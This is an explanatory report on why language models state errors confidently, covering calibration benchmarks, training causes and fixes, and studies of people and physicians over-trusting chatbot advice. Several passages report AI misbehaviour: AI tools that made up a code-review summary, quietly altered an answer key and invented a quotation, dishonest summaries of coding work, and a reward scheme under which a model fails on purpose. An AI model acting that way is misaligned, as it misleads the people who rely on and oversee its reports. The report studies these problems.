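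Models have not become steadily more cautious. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but for a time the rates of Anthropic's models rose. Claude Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50% in the summer of 2026 because it answered more often when unsure, The Decoder reported. Claude Fable 5.1 then reached a record accuracy of 67.2%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from Fable 5's 63.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The extra right and wrong answers canceled out, so its net score didn't change.

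Developers' own figures can look very different from independent ones. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra from September and found that it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured in the same month, but that rate measures something different because it leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

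On 1 September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written for AI models. This was the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded until then. The score counts only right answers, so it doesn't show how confident the model was on the other 41% of questions. The hard-easy effect would suggest that overconfidence is worst on questions like these.

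### Whether longer reasoning helps

The LifeEval results favor reasoning models, but those models differ from the chat models in more than how long they reason. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, which suggests that some reasoning helps. At the high setting it was 0.121, no real difference from the standard setting given the variation between runs.

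By contrast, ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test built around unanswerable questions. It found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer and more likely to confidently invent an answer.

Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience fall in between. Its three highest effort settings gave accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79%, and the published scores imply hallucination rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%. The differences between these rates are not meaningful because they are calculated from rounded figures. At these settings, extra effort raised accuracy slightly but did not visibly make the model more cautious on the questions it failed to answer correctly.

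These results are consistent with each other if reasoning helps mainly on questions that can be worked out. A model can check a calculation or detect that a one-year margin is too narrow. If it never learned an obscure fact, more reasoning steps give it nothing to check its answer against and may only produce a more plausible guess. None of these tests was designed to check this explanation.

### Overstated results in long work

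When a model spends hours on a project and writes a report, its confidence shows in how it describes what it achieved, since there is usually no single answer to which it could attach a percentage. For example, a model asked to invent a better way of training AI would be overconfident if it reported a large improvement when its own experiments found only a small one.

An overstated write-up is harder to catch than a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, because the reader has to compare the claims with the experiments and may have to rerun some of the experiments. Calibration measures also don't apply directly, because the model wasn't asked for a probability.

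There are signs of progress on shorter work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's June safety report, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those figures hold up, the improvement is large, though a summary of code is easier to check than a claim about a new research method.

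While Lee was studying confident errors, AI tools that helped with the coding and analysis made up a summary of a code review, changed an answer key without mentioning it, and invented a quotation to support a point. Lee found these errors by checking the work by hand before publication.

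## Why models state errors confidently, and whether training can fix it

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and it already makes false statements after this stage. Developers then turn it into a chatbot in later stages that reward it for answers that people or grading programs prefer. Most of the overconfidence comes from these later stages.

### Pretraining produces errors with honest probabilities

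During pretraining, the model is penalized more the less probability it gave to the actual next token. Over many similar passages, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so a word that comes next in 70% of cases should get a probability of 70%. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps the model roughly calibrated. If it gave too much probability to all its likelier statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training should find such a simple improvement.

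A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. If it has learned nothing about a stranger's birthday, it might give all 365 dates the same small probability, which is perfectly calibrated. But it has to write one date, and "She was born on March 7" sounds as certain as a true sentence, even though the token probabilities reflect the uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such errors must be. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about as high as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This is because many facts seen only once imply many others never seen. The exact bound subtracts some small terms, so with a billion examples and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, a share of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 19%.

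*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews research from 2022 and 2023 showing that training after pretraining disrupts calibration. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained a model to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy well. A comparison in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

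The same pattern holds in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and chatbot versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The training that turned the pretrained models into chatbots raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE), measured on token probabilities, by 0.13. Formatting the prompt as a chat added another 0.03. The small Gemma 3 4B was the worst case, with its ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.42.

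### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

When a benchmark gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still rank that response below an otherwise fair answer containing invented facts.

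The one-point penalty described earlier is a special case of their remedy, which is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is then worthwhile only if

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

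For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2 points for this threshold, which must be a slip, since a 2-point penalty sets the threshold at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | +0.20 |
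| 95% | 0.95 | +0.80 |

Some exams for people have used such penalties, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also say that tests should state the threshold, because the same policy is then best on every test. If the threshold were hidden, a cautious model would score higher on some tests and a bold one on others, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty was fair.

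This explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they sound sure. A test that counts only right answers gives "B, 30% confident" the same score as "B, 95% confident", so it encourages guessing but not high stated confidence. Benchmarks also affect training only indirectly, through developers' choices, while the rewards used in training act on the model directly.

### How rewards push confidence up

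In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that this makes the model's probabilities much more extreme than the evidence supports. Supervised training instead teaches the model to reproduce example answers, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining.

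A small example shows the difference. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Supervised training on the right answers is best satisfied by giving A a probability of 70%. Under reinforcement learning, a model that picks A with probability *x* expects a reward of

$$0.7x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.3 + 0.4x$$

This is highest at *x* = 1, so the model ends up choosing A every time. Its token probability for A is then 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time.

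Training can also leave a model's stated confidence poorly calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. When rewarded only for right answers, the model reached 63% accuracy, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 each and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get those scores by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

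Training on human preferences can also make models overconfident. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often favor confident answers whether or not they are correct. Training with such a reward model teaches the chatbot to sound sure.

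Xie and colleagues at Amazon compared training methods on identical data covering seven benchmarks. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to a token, either its chosen label or "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
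| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. These results support a weaker claim than their statement that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. In the experiment, supervised training repaired the calibration, but more reward training didn't.

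The repair matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide when to check its answers. The same team let the model consult documents only when its confidence was below a cutoff. Before the repair, raising the cutoff from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence in between. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A company that sends doubtful answers to human reviewers would hardly be able to adjust how many they saw if it used the unrepaired model.

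Other teams report similar results. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO gave about 3% better accuracy than supervised training but left most confidence values near 100%. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a worse outcome, in which discrimination declined steadily as GRPO raised accuracy. The paper's variant of GRPO prevents this decline and matches GRPO's accuracy, so the damage may come from the usual way of computing rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

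### Models trust an answer more when it is their own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format is another source of overconfidence. They asked each model how confident it was that a given answer to a question was correct, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

The models were more confident in the answers presented as their own. Averaged over the six models, the gap was 16 percentage points when the team compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high" (the paper's summary rounds this last gap down to 26%). The gap varied a lot between models. On the percentage measure, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three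 measures.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This bias may also have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's 96% average confidence in the supplied answers described earlier, since Michael and colleagues had told the model those answers were its own.

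A user can apply the remedy with little effort by pasting the answer into a fresh chat as part of their own message and asking how likely it is to be right. On the main test, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the team asked for confidence.

That figure probably overstates the benefit. The team presented all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration on such a set. When the team presented the answers as the user's, the models' confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243%, instead of 100%. The percentage prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The bias persisted on open-ended questions, with gaps of 8 to 20 points. But the team saw little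 sign that the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Better signals inside the model

Miao and Ungar trained the formula described earlier to predict a model's chance of being right from its internal numbers, and it did well on their main example. They had three models answer each question 50 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of right answers.

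The formula amounts to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and so does the corresponding formula for stated confidence. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04. The two signals are therefore about as unrelated as two directions picked at random, which would also be nearly at right angles in such a space.

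The similarity between the two directions changed with the prompt. A second way of measuring it gave values of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. Miao and Ungar therefore apply their correction in a separate run that asks only for the model's confidence. The correction, called steering, adds a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's internal numbers. It cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

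All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The method also measures the model before it answers, so it can detect that a question is likely to be too hard, but not that the model has made a mistake on a question it usually gets right.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the components that inflate a model's stated confidence. They took questions that the model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced the wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one, and traced which components changed the model's tendency to give high confidence scores rather than low ones. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components accounted for most of the effect, and cutting them reduced that tendency by 74% to 79%.

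Steering these components reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 in one 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.570 to 0.020 in another. A low ECE doesn't show that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of questions right and states 20% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The second steered model may have been doing something close to that, since its Brier score was 0.161. A gentler setting gave a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, which suggests that the stronger steering improved calibration but made the model's confidence somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

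Neither method is available to someone using a chatbot through a website, because both need access to the model's internals. The developer would have to build them in.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead. The model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

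$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (p-q)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, honesty pays. What remains is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so accuracy pays too.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two parts of the reward need careful balancing. Without the point for a right answer, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right can expect a reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). The highest possible reward is then zero, and the easiest way to get it is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong, with 0% confidence. When the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

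Doubling the Brier part is a subtler mistake. A model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model does better on hard questions by failing on purpose. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy on questions with some of the source material removed, from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Some replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The model gave up almost entirely on one set of mathematics problems but was hardly affected on another.

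With equal weights, the reward turns out to be a version of Kalai's exam. Imagine setting the same question at every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, and treating a stated confidence of *c* as a decision to answer at every threshold below *c*. Give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − *t*). The total for a right answer and the total for a wrong one are then

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

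Damani and colleagues use exactly these rewards. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of the link. Other weights give rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In most of their experiments, the models' errors shifted accordingly.

Training with the combined reward worked well on the task it was used for and less well elsewhere:

| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on questions about supplied paragraphs | Reward for right answers only | Reward with a Brier term |
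|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE on six other sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In a separate run on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, in the last row, is much better than 0.46, and better than the 0.40 of the model before any of this training. But it is still a large error, and it matters because users mostly ask questions that the developer didn't train on.

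The prompt also included an instruction to write out doubts before stating a number. By itself, this lowered the ordinary model's ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, while the specially trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the instruction. This qualifies Miao and Ungar's finding that solving and rating in one reply harms the confidence rating, since a model can evidently learn to do both when the reward depends on it.

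Stated confidence can also stay bunched around a few values throughout such training, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). If a model never states 40% confidence, training can't reinforce that answer, even where it would sometimes get a higher reward. The paper proposes starting with supervised training on examples that cover the whole range of confidence values.

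Long answers are harder still because they contain many claims, each of which may be right or wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the Brier reward gives a weak signal for such answers, because two attempts at the same answer differ more in what they claim than in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. It instead trains models on pairs of answers with the same claims and different confidence. This setup is closer to the overstated research reports described earlier than any multiple-choice test is.

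### A registered failure and an unregistered rescue

Supervised training can also go wrong, depending on the examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated close to maximum confidence in nearly every answer. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, little better than chance, although a formula applied to the model's internal numbers reached up to 0.837.

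Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set a target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer and that target. The plan, which Cacioli registered before collecting the results, kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

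The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every low-confidence example, so the model learned to output 95% confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which the plan had not included. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time, which works out to an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below its starting level. On general-knowledge questions of a different kind, AUROC improved only from 0.535 to 0.616.

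A reviewer would find those two values far more useful than a constant 95%, but the result comes from one small model and an analysis chosen after the first one failed. The method also needs questions with known answers. Cacioli calls the signal self-consistency, but it counts correct answers rather than matching ones, so a model that repeated the same mistake ten times would get a target of 5%, where agreement alone would have given it 95%.

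### Comparing different models

Outside training, nobody has an answer key, and asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* gives this as the motive for a method that MIT researchers presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The researchers compare answers from different models to find disagreement. If one model answers B in ten runs out of ten while two others answer C and D, the first model is perfectly consistent, but the other models' answers are a reason to check.

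The comparison takes more computation because several models have to answer every question. It can't establish which model is right, since the one that disagrees with the rest may be the only correct one. It also misses any error that the models share.

### Calibrated models are still wrong

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, a hundred of them are wrong. A company that has people review only the answers below 90% will miss all hundred.

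A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer some questions. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, at most 10% of the answers it gives will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are avoidable for this reason. Their extreme example is a program that answers only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". They point out that it would never hallucinate but would leave most questions to people.

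The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier term is closer to what developers can achieve now. It was very well calibrated on its own task, with an ECE of 0.03, but it still got 38% of the questions wrong. Its AUROC was 0.69, which means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong answer had the higher confidence about 31% of the time, counting ties as half.

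## Whether a single reviewer notices a confident error

A reader who doesn't know the subject and doesn't check a chatbot's answer can judge it only by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the wording conveys a model's confidence. They showed people a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

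The readers couldn't see the models' token probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers did:

| Model | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only a little better than chance, which is 0.5.

On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of them right. A reader used to better results could reasonably have guessed higher, but that wouldn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

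### Hedges and length

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. Readers rated an answer less likely to be correct when the wording was less certain. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the hedge. The extra text didn't help them spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

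Those two figures are low partly because the study assigned hedges to questions regardless of how confident the model was. The team therefore looked separately at the cases where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence, and found that readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. This only simulates a chatbot whose hedges match its confidence, but it suggests that such a chatbot would help readers.

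Matching the model's hedges to its confidence didn't make readers' own answers more accurate. Readers chose their own answers to the exam questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. These readers mostly lacked knowledge of the subjects, so they could learn which answers to doubt without being able to correct them.

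### Wrong advice on puzzles people could solve

Shaw and Nave based their account of cognitive surrender on experiments with puzzles that need little knowledge. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each worked on seven such puzzles. Most could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

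In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy is a better measure. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong, including puzzles where they never opened it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with working alone.

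People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so the people using it must have solved about 51% of all the puzzles correctly. They were therefore overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not detectably less confident.

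### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't judge an answer can say so. But in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people with access to a chatbot rarely said they didn't know. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Online text seldom mentions such details, so a chatbot is likely to invent them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

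In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 30% without the chatbot and 76% with it. People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

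Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that was usually wrong, because when advice is good, following it is sensible and dependence is hard to tell from good judgment. Their design shows clearly how a fluent wrong answer affects people's accuracy and confidence, but not that people were foolish to trust it. They argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, since the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person can know beforehand, and someone who had found chatbots good at trivia had little reason to expect this one to fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right. No one has tested whether people would stop admitting ignorance to the same degree if the advice were usually right.

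Money made people somewhat more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, as with Kalai's one-point penalty for models, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the chatbot and money at stake were 74% confident on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but they were right 17% of the time. Because of this overconfidence, they declined only 2% of the questions and lost about 6 cents a question. People without the chatbot lost about 1 cent.

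### A thousand answers

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and rejects them at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment (20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones). The reviewer then catches about 20 errors, misses about 80, and rejects about 66 right answers.

If the reviewer's own answer replaces each rejected one, every rejected right answer becomes wrong, and the number of right answers falls from 900 to at most 854. The true number would be a little lower, because people in the three experiments gave another wrong answer in about a quarter of the cases where they rejected wrong advice.

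The same reasoning works for any rates. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of right answers the reviewer rejects. Replacing answers can raise accuracy only if

$$c(1-a) > r\,a, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a < \frac{c}{c+r}$$

With *c* = 0.202 and *r* = 0.073, this reviewer does more harm than good by overruling the AI once the AI is right more than about 73% of the time.

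The calculation assumes that the rates measured on puzzles, with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, also apply to other material and to a chatbot that is wrong a tenth of the time. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A person who rarely sees errors may look less carefully and catch fewer than 20 errors, while someone who knows the subject may catch more.

Rejections are more useful as a reason to recheck an answer. About 20 of the 86 rejected answers (23%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers. A second person who rechecks those 86 properly would find about 20 errors, compared with about 9 in 86 answers picked at random.

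A common reply to warnings about AI advice is that deferring is sensible when the AI is usually right, and the example also supports this. A person who accepted all 1,000 answers would end up with 900 right, more than the reviewer. By Shaw and Nave's figures, if people had used a chatbot with an accuracy of *p* in the same way, their own accuracy would have been 31.5% + 39.5% × *p*. That exceeds the 45.8% they managed alone when *p* is above about 36%.

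This is a good argument for using the AI, but it doesn't make the user a safeguard. A user who accepts every answer catches none of the 100 errors, so an organization that relies on that user to find them has no protection. Deferring also doesn't require extra confidence, since a person can accept the AI's answer and still think it has a one in ten chance of being wrong.

### Physicians with wrong advice

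Professionals might do better than paid volunteers solving puzzles, and researchers have tested physicians most. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

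Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the second group matched the first on the three unaltered cases, it scored only about 62% on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with wrong advice than with none.

A study of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries does allow that comparison. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had each physician answer 16 questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources, and keep or change their own answer. This is close to the order Shaw recommends. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong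 ones.

The published counts also show how they handled the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

- In 48 of them, the physician had first given the right answer, and kept it 31 times.
- In the other 44, the physician had also started out wrong, and never reached the right answer.

So physicians resisted the AI's errors fairly well when they already knew the answer, but when they didn't, review corrected none of them. Physicians also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right. As in the example of 1,000 answers, review lost more right answers than it gained. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given an accuracy of 87.5%.

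Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves. A physician already persuaded by an answer may be readier to see support for it, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a source that seems to support a wrong answer can make it harder to resist. Showing the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this either. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

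### Right answers marked wrong

As the AI gets more accurate, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. If the AI in the example got 980 of the 1,000 answers right, a reviewer who rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before would reject about 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Something like this has started to happen in physics, with experts who wrote the questions.

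For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. At first they marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each of those cases Astra's answer was right. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

In older tests, many such mistakes had gone unnoticed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In samples from three tests based on existing exercises, only 4 of 152 cases were real errors by the model. Human mistakes did not explain all of the others, because two of the three tests used grading programs that often failed to recognize a right answer in another form, such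 as *P*/(3√6) where the key had √6*P*/18. On the third, UGPhysics, the question or the official solution was faulty in 18 of the 22 cases.

Questions that experts had written specially for such tests also contained errors. In a test on the theory of solids and liquids, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions or their solutions and dropped one more. For the three exercise-based tests, however, Ansari and colleagues re-examined only answers marked wrong, so they could not have found wrong answers that had been marked right.

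The errors that remain may also become harder to see. In *TheoPhysEval*, the weaker models made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer errors, and Chandra and colleagues describe them as subtle. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. A reviewer who recognized the paper might find that answer more convincing.

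### What helps a reviewer

Expertise helps, but it isn't full protection. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

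| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital could have learned almost nothing from those cases about who could catch an error. The people who gain most from AI can also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

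Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short reasoning test, followed it less often.

Pay and feedback together had a larger effect than anything else Shaw and Nave tried. In their third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. Applied to the 1,000 answers, their rates give:

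| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers at the end, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pay or feedback | 20 | 112 | 808 |
| With pay and feedback | 42 | 70 | 872 |

Even the better group would do worse than someone who accepted all 1,000 answers, and would still miss more than half of the errors. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues tried pay on its own, and accuracy with the chatbot rose by only 5 to 7 points, still well below accuracy without AI. This suggests that feedback matters, although the tasks were very different. Feedback works quickly when half of the advice is wrong, but a reviewer who sees one error in ten answers would need much longer to learn when to be careful, and many reviewers never find out what they missed.

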